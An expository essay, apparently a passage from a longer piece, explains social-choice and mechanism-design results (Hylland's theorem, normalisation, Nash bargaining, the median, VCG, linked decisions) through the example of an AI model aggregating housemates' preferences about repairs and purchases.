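The proof by Dutta and colleagues starts with two people. Suppose Ana's favourite is X, while Chloe values Y at 1, X at 0.99 and W at 0.5. Chloe could get X for certain by claiming it as her favourite, because she and Ana would then agree. Honesty must therefore give her an expected value of at least 0.99, or she would gain by lying. This limits W's chance to at most 2 per cent. As the value she places on X approaches 1, that limit approaches zero.

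X and Y then share the probability between them. The only part of Ana's report that can affect her share is her favourite, since otherwise she would adjust the other numbers to increase it. Dutta and colleagues then argue that each person's share stays the same whatever the two favourites are and whichever person is nearly indifferent.

The remaining step is to show that a compromise never gets any probability. Suppose Ana and Chloe have shares of 50 per cent each, and that when both value W almost as much as their favourites, the rule gives W a 20 per cent chance and X and Y 40 per cent each. Now consider an Ana whose real favourite is W, with X just behind it and Y worth nothing to her. If she is honest, she gets W half the time and Y half the time. If she claims that X is her favourite, she gets X or W 60 per cent of the time, and she likes the two almost equally, so she does better by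 lying. To prevent this, the rule has to give Y at least 50 per cent. By the same argument for Chloe, it also has to give X at least 50 per cent, which leaves nothing for W.

This was the most favourable case for W, because under a strategyproof rule an option's chance of being chosen can't fall when someone reports valuing it more. W therefore gets no probability in less favourable cases either. Dutta and colleagues extend the result to larger groups by treating two people who report the same thing as one person, then adding people one at a time.

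John Hegeman of Stanford University noticed that the step in the published proof comparing Ana's near-indifference with Chloe's swaps the order of two limits without justification. In an erratum to *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) repaired half of that step but could complete it only by adding an assumption, such as that an option everybody likes least must get no probability. Their argument therefore proves a slightly narrower theorem than the one they stated in 2007.

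But Hylland's theorem doesn't depend on that argument. Börgers and Smith attribute the result to his original paper and mention a separate proof by Shasikanta Nandeibam. Nandeibam's *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences* (2013) allows people to have several equal favourites. Strategyproofness and unanimity then lead to a "weak random dictatorship", in which one person is chosen by lot and the result is always one of that person's favourites. If everyone has a single favourite, this works like an ordinary random dictatorship.

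Dutta and colleagues found one limited exception. If every preference between two options must have at least some fixed minimum strength, rules other than random dictatorships can be strategyproof and respect unanimity. But as that minimum shrinks towards zero, any convergent sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship.

### Honesty that pays on average

Strategyproofness is a strict requirement, because honesty has to be best whatever the others report. A designer could instead ask only that honesty be best on average, given each person's beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest. Economists call this weaker requirement *Bayesian incentive compatibility*.

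Börgers and Postl studied the weaker requirement with two people and three options in *Efficient compromising* (2009). Both people and the assistant know that the two rank the options in opposite orders, but only each person knows how much she values the middle option. Suppose Ana likes X best and Chloe likes Y best, with W in the middle for both. Each gives her favourite a value of 1 and the other's favourite 0. To maximise total utility, the assistant should choose W when their values for it add up to more than 1. Otherwise X and Y are equally good, and it can toss a coin between them.

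Ana can gain by exaggerating even if she knows how Chloe's values are distributed. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to Ana, so if she values W at 0.6, she wants the assistant to choose W as often as possible. If Chloe's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an honest report gets Ana W 60 per cent of the time and the toss otherwise, which is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56 on average. Reporting 1 gets her W practically every time, which is worth 0.6. If she valued W at 0.4, she would report 0 to get the coin toss.

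Börgers and Postl study a setting in which, according to the abstract of *Efficient compromising*, no rule both gets people to report their utilities truthfully and makes efficient decisions. They therefore look for second-best rules, which give up some efficiency to keep people honest.

Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, extended the impossibility to any number of people and any number of options, including two. People's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and may be correlated, so Ana may expect Ben to share her tastes. The main restriction is that every combination of payoffs must be possible. A rule is ex ante efficient if no other rule would give someone a higher expected payoff without lowering anyone else's. Under these conditions, only dictatorships are both ex ante efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible.

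Their proof shows why beliefs don't help. An ex ante efficient rule has to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, just as an impartial aggregator does. Unless one person has all the weight, somebody has a positive weight of no more than half. That person can report 1 for their best option and 0 for their worst. Doing so never hurts them, whatever the others report, and sometimes helps if the others are honest, so honesty can't be best on average.

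If the house gives up full efficiency, it still has some reasonable choices. Kikuchi and Koriyama review earlier work on decisions between two options, which found that majority voting does best among Bayesian incentive compatible rules if people's preferences are independent and the set-up favours no person or option. Under those conditions, the house loses 4 units when it outvotes Chloe, but no other Bayesian incentive compatible rule would do better on average. If preferences are correlated, some other rule may do better. For decisions among three or more options, Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a rule by Kim that uses relative intensities and achieves more total welfare than any rule based on rankings alone.

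But even the weaker requirement makes it hard to use the overall scale of someone's numbers. Ehlers and colleagues showed that if a rule meets this requirement and slight changes in intensity never cause sudden jumps in the outcome, multiplying all of Ana's numbers by ten can't change the chances she expects for each option. Under a stricter version of this smoothness condition, only her ranking can affect those chances.

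Börgers and Smith dropped the requirement that people behave the same way whatever they believe about one another. For two people, they found rules that, judged by each person's own expectations, never do worse than random dictatorship and sometimes do better. But if we judge by what actually happens given both people's true preferences, no rule can match random dictatorship's total utility in every case and beat it in some.

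### Ranking instead of choosing

The household could instead ask the assistant for a list of repairs in order of priority, which leaves more room for compromise than choosing a single repair. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) examined rules that combine several people's rankings into one. He assumed that people want the final list to disagree with their own on as few pairs of options as possible. If Ana puts the kitchen above the heating and the list reverses them, that counts as one disagreement.

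Lederer proved that no strategyproof rule can both treat everyone equally and avoid contradicting comparisons on which everybody agrees if there are five or more options and an even number of people. The same is true for four options when the number of people is a multiple of four. He proved the smallest cases by writing the requirements as a logical formula and using a computer to show that it could not be satisfied. For two people and five options, the formula had 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses. A separate proof-checking program verified the theorem.

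The impossibility doesn't hold in some small cases. The Kemeny rule, which picks the list with the fewest total disagreements with people's rankings, is strategyproof for three options if it breaks ties suitably. Lederer found by computer search that suitable rules exist for four options and three or five people, so Ana, Ben and Chloe could rank four repairs with no incentive to lie. With five or more options and an odd number of people, the impossibility holds if the list must follow every comparison on which all but one person agree.

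In one of Lederer's examples, five people use the Kemeny rule to rank options a, b, c and d. One of them prefers the order b, c, d, a, but the rule produces d, a, b, c, which matches her preferences on two of the six pairs. If she swaps b and c on her ballot, the result becomes c, d, a, b, which matches her preferences on three.

Lederer used the *incentive ratio* to measure how much a liar could gain. It is the most that lying can multiply the number of pairs that go a person's way. Her gain from two pairs to three is a ratio of 1.5. Ten options form 45 pairs, and the Kemeny rule's incentive ratio for them is between 35 and 45. The ratio has no upper limit for rules that award points for each position in a ranking, because a person may get no pairs by being honest and some by lying. It is much lower, at 8, for a rule that orders options by the worst position anyone gives them.

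Lederer argues that a low ratio could discourage lying, because people need time and effort to learn what others want and work out which lie would help them. But the ratio describes the worst case, so even under a rule with a high ratio, people may rarely gain much by lying.

### How far the theorems reach

Gibbard defines a rule as open to manipulation if somebody can gain by lying in even one logically possible situation. The theorems don't show how common such situations are or how much people lose in them.

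For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a different favourite repair. Each values their own favourite at 1, a fourth repair, W, at 0.9 and everything else at 0. An assistant that adds up their numbers picks W, by 2.7 to 1. If Ana falsely reports that W is worth 0 to her, W still wins by 1.8 to 1, so she gains nothing. But suppose everyone valued W at 0.45, for a total of 1.35, and Ben also valued Ana's favourite at 0.2, bringing the total for her favourite to 1.2. The same lie would then cut W's total to 0.9, and Ana's favourite would win. With Ben's value at 0.2, lying about W helps her only when the value they all give W is between 0.4 and 0.6. Lying is also risky, because if all three housemates did it in the first case, their favourites would tie at 1 each, and drawing lots would give each a one in three chance of their favourite instead of a certain 0.9.

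This is less reassuring about an impartial aggregator than it looks. Ana needs to know roughly what the others want before she can safely lie about W, but she can overstate her best option and understate her worst without knowing this. When there are only two options, overstating one and understating the other is all the exaggeration she needs.

Putting everyone on a common scale would stop Ana from multiplying all her numbers. But Hylland's theorem already assumes a scale from 0 to 1, so rescaling can't make people honest about the values in between. To avoid the impossibility results, a designer has to change one of the theorems' other assumptions.

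The impossibility theorems assume, for instance, that people may have any preferences at all. In the thermostat example, everyone wants the temperature as close as possible to their own ideal. When preferences are restricted like this, choosing the median report is strategyproof. Even then, as Ehlers and colleagues point out, a strategyproof rule can use only people's ideal points, not how much they mind missing them.

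The theorems also leave out payments. If each report had a price, Ana's expected gain in the proof for two options would become

*t* × *p*(*r*) − the price of *r*.

Her best report would now depend on *t*. Chloe has more at stake than Ana, so she would pay more for the same increase in her chances, and the assistant could learn something from what each was willing to pay.

Repeated decisions can have a similar effect without money. The theorems treat each choice on its own, so Ana can claim every month that the current repair matters more to her than anything else. Kikuchi and Koriyama note that Jackson and Sonnenschein found a way to make nearly efficient decisions by linking many independent copies of the same problem. If the monthly decisions were linked, Ana might have to say which few months matter most to her.

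Finally, the theorems assume that lying has no downside for the liar and that the assistant has only people's reports or actions as evidence. But refusing to eat in the kitchen is a nuisance for Ana, and she may also dislike lying to the people she lives with. A thermometer in Chloe's bedroom would give the assistant evidence that doesn't depend on what Ana says.

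## Putting everyone on the same scale

If exaggeration is mostly a problem of units, normalisation should fix it. Once the assistant puts everyone on a common scale, it makes no difference whether Ana multiplies all her numbers by 5.1 or by 5,000.

### Range and variance

The simplest method is *range normalisation*, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. If person *i* reports *u*ᵢ(*o*) for option *o*, the assistant replaces that number with

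(*u*ᵢ(*o*) − minᵢ) ÷ (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest numbers that person gives to any option. If Ana reports 2, 5 and 11 for three options, they become 0, 0.33 and 1. If she reports 20, 50 and 110, she ends up with the same three numbers.

Adding up these rescaled utilities is called relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens derived it from weaker versions of the conditions Kenneth Arrow set for a group decision. One of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly dropped the part of this condition that stops intensity from counting. They proved that, for preferences over lotteries, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the weakened conditions. The original condition has to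 be dropped, according to a passage quoted at the start of their abstract, because we can't judge that one person prefers X to Y more strongly than another prefers Y to X without knowing how each of them compares X and Y with other alternatives.

*Variance normalisation* uses the spread of all a person's numbers instead of only the two extremes. The assistant replaces *u*ᵢ(*o*) with

(*u*ᵢ(*o*) − meanᵢ) ÷ σᵢ,

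where σᵢ is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from that person's mean. Ana's 2, 5 and 11 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 3.74, so they become −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. Both formulas would divide by zero for someone who is indifferent among all the options, but that person's numbers can't affect the choice, so the assistant can leave them alone.

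### Equal say

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that the 0-to-1 scale was specially fair, because other scales look just as symmetrical. For example, another scale gives each person's worst option 0 and makes their numbers add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, reply that some scales are better than others at giving everyone equal influence, which they call "equal say". They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh the theories fairly, but they regard comparing people's utilities as formally the same problem.

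They reject Sen's alternative because it treats mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose Ana loves one of four options and is indifferent among the rest, while Ben hates one and is indifferent among the rest. If each person's numbers must add up to 1, Ana reports 1, 0, 0, 0 and Ben reports ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0. The gap between the option Ana loves and her other options is then three times the gap between the option Ben hates and his other options. Range and variance normalisation both make these gaps equal.

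Range normalisation works badly for a different pair of people. Suppose that, out of ten options, Ana finds five good and five bad, so she has five 1s and five 0s. Ben has one option at 1, one at 0 and eight close to 0.5. When the choice is among those eight, Ben's scores barely differ, while Ana's can differ by as much as 1. Ana's standard deviation is 0.5 and Ben's is about 0.22, so variance normalisation more than doubles Ben's numbers relative to hers. A person who exaggerates by reporting 1 for everything she likes and 0 for everything else produces numbers just like Ana's.

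Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer a geometrical argument. They treat a person's utilities as a point with one coordinate for each option. Someone who is indifferent among all the options lies on the diagonal line where every coordinate is equal, and has no influence. The further a point is from that line, the more influence the person has. If we measure distance in the ordinary way, giving everyone the same distance means giving everyone the same variance. If we measure it only by the coordinate that differs most from the line, we get range normalisation instead. They admit that ordinary distance isn't obviously the right measure.

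Their other argument is based on voting power. They assume complete uncertainty about who else will take part and what those others want, then consider giving one person a tiny amount of extra weight. People have equal say if the extra weight would improve the expected result by the same amount whoever received it, measured on that person's own normalised scale. Only variance normalisation achieves this. If we count how often a person changes the result and ignore how much the change matters to them, the argument supports another method, which equalises the average gap between pairs of options.

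### What the common scale costs Chloe

When the only options are the kitchen (X) and the heating (Y), range normalisation turns Ana's and Ben's 1-unit preferences for X and Chloe's 6-unit preference for Y all into 1. X wins by 2 to 1 even though everyone was honest, and the house gets 2 units of welfare when it could have had 6. Variance normalisation turns each person's two numbers into 1 and −1, so X wins again. With two options, either method is a majority vote, and Ana's preference would count as much as Chloe's even if it were a thousandth of a unit.

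Whether this is a loss depends on what the scale is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes. Someone might believe that everyone's best and worst options really are equally far apart, in which case Chloe never had 6 units to lose. Someone else might accept that Chloe cares more but deliberately dampen her preferences because they think it unfair for a person with extremely strong preferences to dominate. Or there may be no fact about how the units compare, and the scale is only a way to reach a fair agreement. We assumed at the start that the housemates' units are comparable, so only the second purpose applies here, and dampening Chloe's preferences leaves her with a cold bedroom.

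A longer list of options can bring some of the lost information back. Suppose someone adds the option of removing the kitchen altogether. For Ana and Ben this is 9 units worse than mending the heating, and for Chloe it is 4 units worse than repainting. Everyone's numbers now span 10 units:

| | Repaint (X) | Heating (Y) | Remove the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
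| Chloe | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0 |

Y wins, because adding the terrible option shows how little Ana and Ben care which of the other two is chosen. Nobody would ever choose to remove the kitchen, but adding that option changed the result, so whoever writes the list of options has some control over the decision. Chloe could have suggested removing the kitchen for that reason.

Normalising each decision separately can also make the assistant's choices form a cycle. Suppose that, from best to worst, Ana ranks the options X, the bicycle rack (W), Y; Ben ranks them W, Y, X; and Chloe ranks them Y, X, W. Given two options at a time, the assistant picks X over W, W over Y, and Y over X, each time by two people to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method of this kind can produce such cycles if it rescales each decision separately. They prefer a "broad" version, which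 sets each person's scale once, using all the decisions that might come up, so that some decisions can matter more to a person than others.

If the best and worst things that could happen in the house are 10 units apart for everyone, a broad scale puts Ana's and Ben's preferences at 0.1 each and Chloe's at 0.6, and the heating wins. A person who felt everything ten times as strongly would still get no extra weight, because her preferences would be scaled down by the same factor. However, the assistant has to know how the kitchen compares with everything else Ana might ever care about. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they are describing which choice is correct, but a working assistant also needs a procedure for finding it. If it relies on what Ana reports, she needs to claim slightly more than 0.5 for the kitchen to win, the same fivefold exaggeration as before.

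### Lies that fit the scale

People can still lie about the numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the repairs are finished and the housemates can buy a sofa, a table or a bookcase, or leave the money unspent. Their true values already run from 0 to 1.

| | Sofa | Table | Bookcase | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0 |

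The table wins if everyone is honest. If Ana reports 0 for the table, its total falls to 1.5, the sofa wins, and she gains 0.4. Any report below 0.5 would have worked. Chloe could have done the same, since she also prefers the sofa to the table. The damage is small here because the sofa's true total is only 0.1 lower than the table's.

Ana's lie also works under variance normalisation, which divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation. With honest reports, the table beats the sofa by 5.17 to 4.97. When Ana reports 0 for the table, her standard deviation rises slightly, so her support for the sofa drops from 2.36 to 2.31. But her support for the table drops from 1.41 to 0, and the sofa wins by 4.92 to 3.75.

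Variance normalisation does better when Ana has no idea what the others want. Suppose that every extra point she gives an option, compared with her average, raises its chance of winning by the same small amount. We can then measure how much a report helps her by subtracting her true average of 0.4 from each option's true value, multiplying the difference by the number the assistant uses for that option, and adding up the results. Under range normalisation, honesty scores 0.72, but reporting 1 for both the sofa and the table scores 0.8. Under variance normalisation, honesty scores 1.70 and the same lie scores 1.60. No lie can beat honesty under variance normalisation, because among all reports with the same spread, the sum is largest when the reported numbers are in proportion to the true ones.

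But housemates usually know roughly what the others want, so Ana can use all her influence on the choice between the sofa and the table. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked on normalisation with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and isn't a dictatorship is vulnerable to lying. This agrees with Hylland's theorem.

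When people are dividing goods rather than choosing a single option, widespread lying can still produce a reasonable result. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* studies a relative utilitarian rule to which people can report any utilities they like, provided each extra amount of a good never adds more than the last. Sobel compared the results with a market in which everyone has the same income and buys what they like, up to the total amount of each good that exists, at prices that match supply and demand. Any division this market could reach with people's true preferences is also a Nash equilibrium of the reporting game. Under further conditions, these are the only equilibria in which people don't randomise their reports.

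### Multiplying instead of adding

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that needs no common scale. Let *d*ᵢ be the utility person *i* would get if the group failed to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome *o* that maximises the product of everyone's gains over disagreement:

(*u*₁(*o*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*o*) − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ(*o*) − *d*ₙ).

If Ana multiplies all her numbers by ten, every product becomes ten times larger, and the same outcome still has the largest one. Nash proved that maximizing the product is the only rule with these four properties (Kıbrıs, 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). It never passes up an outcome that would help someone and hurt nobody. It treats people alike when their positions are alike. Changing a person's unit or zero point doesn't change its choice, and neither does removing options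 it wouldn't have chosen.

Suppose the housemates in the kitchen dispute can agree on a lottery, and that if they don't agree, each ends up no better off than with the repair they like less. If *p* is the chance of X, the product is *p* × *p* × 6(1 − *p*). The 6 scales the product equally for every *p*, so it doesn't affect which *p* makes the product largest, which is ⅔. The house then gets 3.33 units on average, the same as under a random dictatorship with equal chances.

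Ana no longer gains by exaggerating how much she wants the kitchen, but she can gain by claiming to need an agreement less. Suppose she says that she would rather spend nothing than mend the heating, and rates spending nothing halfway between the two repairs. Her factor in the product becomes *p* − 0.5, and the chance of X rises to about 79 per cent.

People can also misreport the curvature of their utility, meaning how quickly extra amounts lose their value. Ana and Ben are dividing a garden bed, and neither may plant anything until they agree. Ana's utility equals her share, *x*. Ben's is √*y*, where *y* is his share, so a quarter of the bed for certain is as good to him as an even chance of getting all of it. The Nash solution maximises

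(1 − *y*) × √*y*,

which is largest at *y* = ⅓. If Ben claims that his utility is also a straight line, the assistant maximises (1 − *y*) × *y* instead and gives him half. By his true utility function he gains about 22 per cent. If he had claimed 2*y*, he would still have got half, because doubling makes no difference.

Ben did badly when he was honest because he was the more cautious of the two. A small share already satisfied him fairly well, so the product rises fastest when the assistant gives the rest to Ana. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, uses the same numbers for a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, and shows that each side does better by acting less risk-averse, whatever the other side reports. He credits the general result to Yakar Kannai (1977) and to Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences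 and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Under the Nash rule, each person's dominant strategy is to claim the least curved utility function that fits their ranking. When there is only one good to divide, everyone claims a linear utility function and the good is split equally.

The result assumes that nobody can credibly claim to enjoy risk, so the most extreme curve a liar can report is a straight line. A person's behaviour can contradict a false claim about curvature, unlike a false claim about units. If Ben says his utility is a straight line and then accepts a quarter of the bed over a coin toss for all of it, the assistant has evidence that he lied.

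Other bargaining rules create the same temptation. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained, so Ben gets about 38 per cent of the bed if he is honest and half if he claims a straight line. When there are several goods, people can also lie about which ones they prefer, and no strategy is best whatever the others do. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) analysed this game for two people. According to Kıbrıs, when both people report straight-line utilities in equilibrium, the division is one they could have reached by starting with equal shares and trading at market prices. Kıbrıs extended this to larger groups and found a counterpart for goods that everyone shares, where each person has their own price. Both extensions require people to prefer having some of everything to going without something. He gives an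 example of a shared good where this assumption fails and another outcome would help someone, compared with the equilibrium, without hurting anyone.

### The median

The thermostat problem is easier because each person's preferences have a single peak, at their ideal temperature. The economist Hervé Moulin analysed rules for such preferences in 1980. If the assistant uses the median instead of the mean, reports of 18, 20 and 25 give 20 degrees, and the result is still 20 if Chloe reports 30 or 1,000. She can change it only by reporting less than 20, which would make the room colder, and Ana can change it only by reporting more than 20, which would make the room even further above her ideal. Ben already has his ideal temperature.

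The median is just as insensitive to honest differences in intensity. Suppose Chloe has a circulation problem and each squared degree of discomfort is six times as bad for her. The temperature with the least total discomfort would then be

(18 + 20 + 6 × 25) ÷ 8 = 23.5 degrees,

but the median is still 20. A designer who knows in advance that cold does more harm than heat could choose the highest report instead, which would give Chloe her 25 degrees. Nobody can gain by lying under that rule either, since Chloe would only overheat herself by reporting more. But the designer has to favour warmth before hearing from anyone, and the room will be at 25 even in a month when Chloe barely minds the cold.

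Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, worked out which rules resist lying in this way. They studied groups that judge facts, such as the weight of an ox, but their definition of manipulation also applies to the thermostat. A person can manipulate a rule if a false report would ever move the group's answer toward what that person really thinks. Dietrich and List proved that a rule that accepts every consistent set of judgments prevents this only if it meets two conditions. The answer to each question must depend only on what people say about that question, and it must stay the same if someone changes their report to match it. Averaging fails the second condition. The mean of 18, 20 and 25 is 21, but if Chloe changes her report from 25 to 21, the mean falls to 19.67.

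Those two conditions are necessary, but a full guarantee requires two more. The answer must stay the same whenever someone's report moves closer to it without passing it. And if someone whose report matches the answer changes that report, the answer must not move further in that direction than the report did. The median meets all four conditions, as does any rule that always picks the report at another fixed place in the order, such as the highest.

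The median works less well when a group has to settle several connected questions. Suppose the housemates are choosing a heater's power, how many hours to run it each day and how much electricity it will use.

| | Power (kW) | Hours | Electricity (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 9 |

Each person's plan makes sense, but the combined plan doesn't, because a 2 kW heater running for 4 hours uses 8 kWh, not 9. Dietrich and List proved that when at least three questions constrain one another in this way, no rule can always give consistent answers while also treating people equally, favouring neither of two competing sets of answers and preventing manipulation.

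The house could take the median power and the median hours and multiply them, which gives 8 kWh. But if Ana cares mainly about using 9 kWh, she can report a power of 2.25 kW instead of her true 1 kW. The median power becomes 2.25 kW, and the heater uses 9 kWh. Dietrich and List add that whether people take such opportunities depends on how much they know about the others' views and whether they care about being truthful.

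## Making strong claims cost something

The median and the common scale guard against exaggeration by discarding part of what people say. Another approach, which the impossibility theorems don't rule out, is to let people claim whatever they like but require them to give up something when they make a strong claim, either money or the chance to make another strong claim later.

### Paying for the loss you cause

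The best-known payment rule is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG), which takes its name from three economists who published their work in 1961, 1971 and 1973. The assistant still picks the option with the highest total of reported utilities. It then charges each person for the loss their report causes the others:

payment = the most the others could have had without this person − what the others get from the assistant's choice.

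We'll assume for now that money is worth the same to all three housemates, so payments and repairs can be measured in the same units. If everyone is honest, the heating (Y) wins by 6 to 2. Without Chloe, the house would have repainted the kitchen (X), which is worth 2 to Ana and Ben together. They lose that 2 because of her, so she pays 2. The heating is worth 6 to her, so she ends up 4 better off. Ana and Ben pay nothing, because Y would have won without either of them.

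Ana can still force X by reporting more than 5. Without her, the others would have had Y, which is worth 6 to Chloe. With X, they get only the 1 that it is worth to Ben. Ana therefore pays 6 − 1 = 5 for a kitchen that is worth 1 to her. She pays the same whether she reports 5.1 or 50, because her payment depends on what the others report and on which option wins.

The same reasoning covers any number of people and options. Ana ends up with her true utility from the chosen option minus her payment. If we write the payment out, that equals

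her true utility + the others' reported utilities − a number she can't change.

So Ana wants the assistant to pick the option that maximises the sum of her true utility and everyone else's reported utilities, which it does if she tells the truth. VCG is therefore strategyproof, and Chloe's stronger preference still counts for more.

### Collusion, leftover money and wealth

VCG protects the house against one person lying alone, but two people who both exaggerate can win without paying. If Ana and Ben both report 10, X wins by 20 to 6. Without Ana, X would still have won by 10 to 6, so she pays nothing, and neither does Ben. Chloe loses 6 units and could win only by reporting more than 20 and paying 20. Ana and Ben avoid paying as long as each reports more than 6. If they reported 4 each, X would still win by 8 to 6, but each would pay 2.

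Neither of them would gain by breaking the agreement. If Ana went back to reporting an honest 1, X would still win by 11 to 6 and she would still pay nothing, though Ben would owe 5. She might not need a partner either. If she could register an imaginary lodger with the assistant and report 10 from each account, X would win and neither account would owe anything. An assistant that takes instructions from other software agents would have to make sure that each one represents a different person.

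The 2 units Chloe pays also have to go somewhere. If the assistant splits them between Ana and Ben, Ana has a new reason to lie. By reporting 4.9 instead of 1, she raises the total for X to 5.9. Y still wins, but Chloe now pays 5.9, and Ana's half is 2.95 instead of 1. The problem is a general one, because of a classic result recalled in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025). When a decision affects everyone and nobody can opt out, no mechanism can be fully efficient and strategyproof while always returning exactly what it collects.

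If the money leaves the house instead, the housemates are 4 units better off in total, which is still more than the 2 they would get from a majority vote. But if Chloe preferred Y by only 2.1 units, she would still pay 2, leaving the housemates only 0.1 better off in total. A majority vote for the kitchen would then have been much better for them.

The assumption that money is worth the same to everyone also matters. Suppose a unit of welfare is worth $100 to Ana, who is well off, and $10 each to Ben and Chloe. If everyone reports honestly, Ana values X at $100, Ben values X at $10, and Chloe values Y at $60. X wins and Ana pays $50, which is worth half a unit of welfare to her, for a kitchen worth one unit. Chloe loses the 6 units she would have gained from Y, although nobody has lied.

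This objection has held up real pricing schemes. William Vickrey, the first of the three economists behind VCG, proposed congestion pricing for the New York subway in 1952. Manhattan began charging drivers only in January 2025, with a peak charge of $9 instead of the planned $15 (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025, *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*). Opponents argued, among other things, that the charge would hurt poorer communities that depend on driving into Manhattan. Toll lanes on some American highways are nicknamed "Lexus lanes" because of a similar concern that they favor the rich.

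### Linking decisions

Strong claims could instead use up some of a housemate's future influence, which the assistant can hand out equally. Suppose it makes one decision a month, and each person has 6 units at stake about twice a year and 1 unit in the other months. The assistant lets each person claim 6 units twice a year. If Ana uses one of these claims on the kitchen, X wins by 7 to 6 and she gains 1 unit. But she may then have no strong claim left when her own heating breaks down later in the year.

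Jackson and Sonnenschein turned this idea into a general theorem in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007). Their voting example has only two people, so suppose Ben is away and Ana and Chloe have to choose between two options. Each prefers one option by either 1 or 2 units, and the four possible preferences are equally likely for each person. In a single decision, both would always claim 2, so the best the assistant can do without favouring a person or an option is to hold a vote and toss a coin if they disagree.

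Now suppose they face two such decisions at once, and each person must claim 2 units on one and 1 on the other. If they agree about a decision, they get what they both want. If they disagree, the larger claim wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Say Ana values a blue hallway at 2 units and having the sofa by the window at 1, while Chloe opposes the blue hallway by 1 unit and the sofa's placement by 2. Separate coin tosses would give them a total of 3 units on average, and one time in four each would win the decision she cared less about. With linked decisions, Ana gets the blue hallway and Chloe keeps the sofa away from the window, for a total of 4 units.

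Ana has no reason to swap her claims. From her point of view, Chloe is equally likely to claim 1 or 2 on either decision. If they disagree, a claim of 1 gives Ana a 25 per cent chance of winning, because Chloe must also claim 1 and Ana must then win the toss. A claim of 2 gives her a 75 per cent chance. The extra 50 percentage points are worth 1 unit where she has 2 at stake, but only half a unit where she has 1.

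If Ana cares strongly about both decisions, she has to lie and say she cares only weakly about one, which she may as well pick at random. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) worked out how much this matters in an extended draft of the same paper. When two people disagree and one cares more, a separate vote picks the wrong option half the time. Linking two decisions cuts this to a quarter. The chance of error is zero if both people care more about one decision than the other, 25 per cent if only one person does, and 50 per cent if neither does. The middle case is twice as likely as each of the others because it can arise with either person, so the average is 25 per cent.

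Linking more decisions helps further. With *K* decisions, each person may call *K*/2 of them strong. A person's true number of strong preferences will usually be close to *K*/2 when *K* is large, just as many coin tosses give close to half heads. The share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*. In this example it averages about 4 per cent for 100 decisions and 0.4 per cent for 10,000.

The general version works for any number of people and options. The designer first picks an ex ante efficient rule that they would use if everyone were honest. Each person then reports a utility function for every decision, and each possible utility function must appear in their reports as often as its known probability predicts. The assistant applies the rule as if all the reports were true.

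People stay honest because the original rule is efficient. Suppose Ana could gain by calling some weak preferences strong and an equal number of strong ones weak. The others would face the same mix of claims from her as before, so on average the swap wouldn't affect them. The designer could then have built the same swap into the original rule, making Ana better off without making anyone else worse off, so the rule wouldn't have been efficient. Jackson and Sonnenschein also prove that anyone who is as honest as the budget allows can expect nearly the intended utility, whatever the others do. Every Bayesian equilibrium therefore approaches the intended result as the number of decisions grows.

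Their mechanism also resists the kind of collusion that defeats VCG. For groups of three or more, the assistant checks whether people's claims are statistically independent. If Ana and Ben saved their strong claims for the months when Chloe used hers, their joint claims in those months would not match the known distribution. The assistant would then replace their reports with random ones. As the number of decisions grows, the most anyone can gain from such an agreement shrinks to zero.

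### The 2022 correction

According to the published theorem, there is an equilibrium in which each person lies about as few decisions as the budget allows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, showed that this isn't always true when people can have three or more kinds of preference. Suppose Ana is equally likely to want curry, pizza or soup on any evening, and over three evenings she must ask for each once. She really wants curry, curry and pizza. She could lie once, by asking for curry, soup and pizza. But if she would hate having soup on an evening when she wants curry, she may prefer to lie twice, by asking for curry, pizza and soup.

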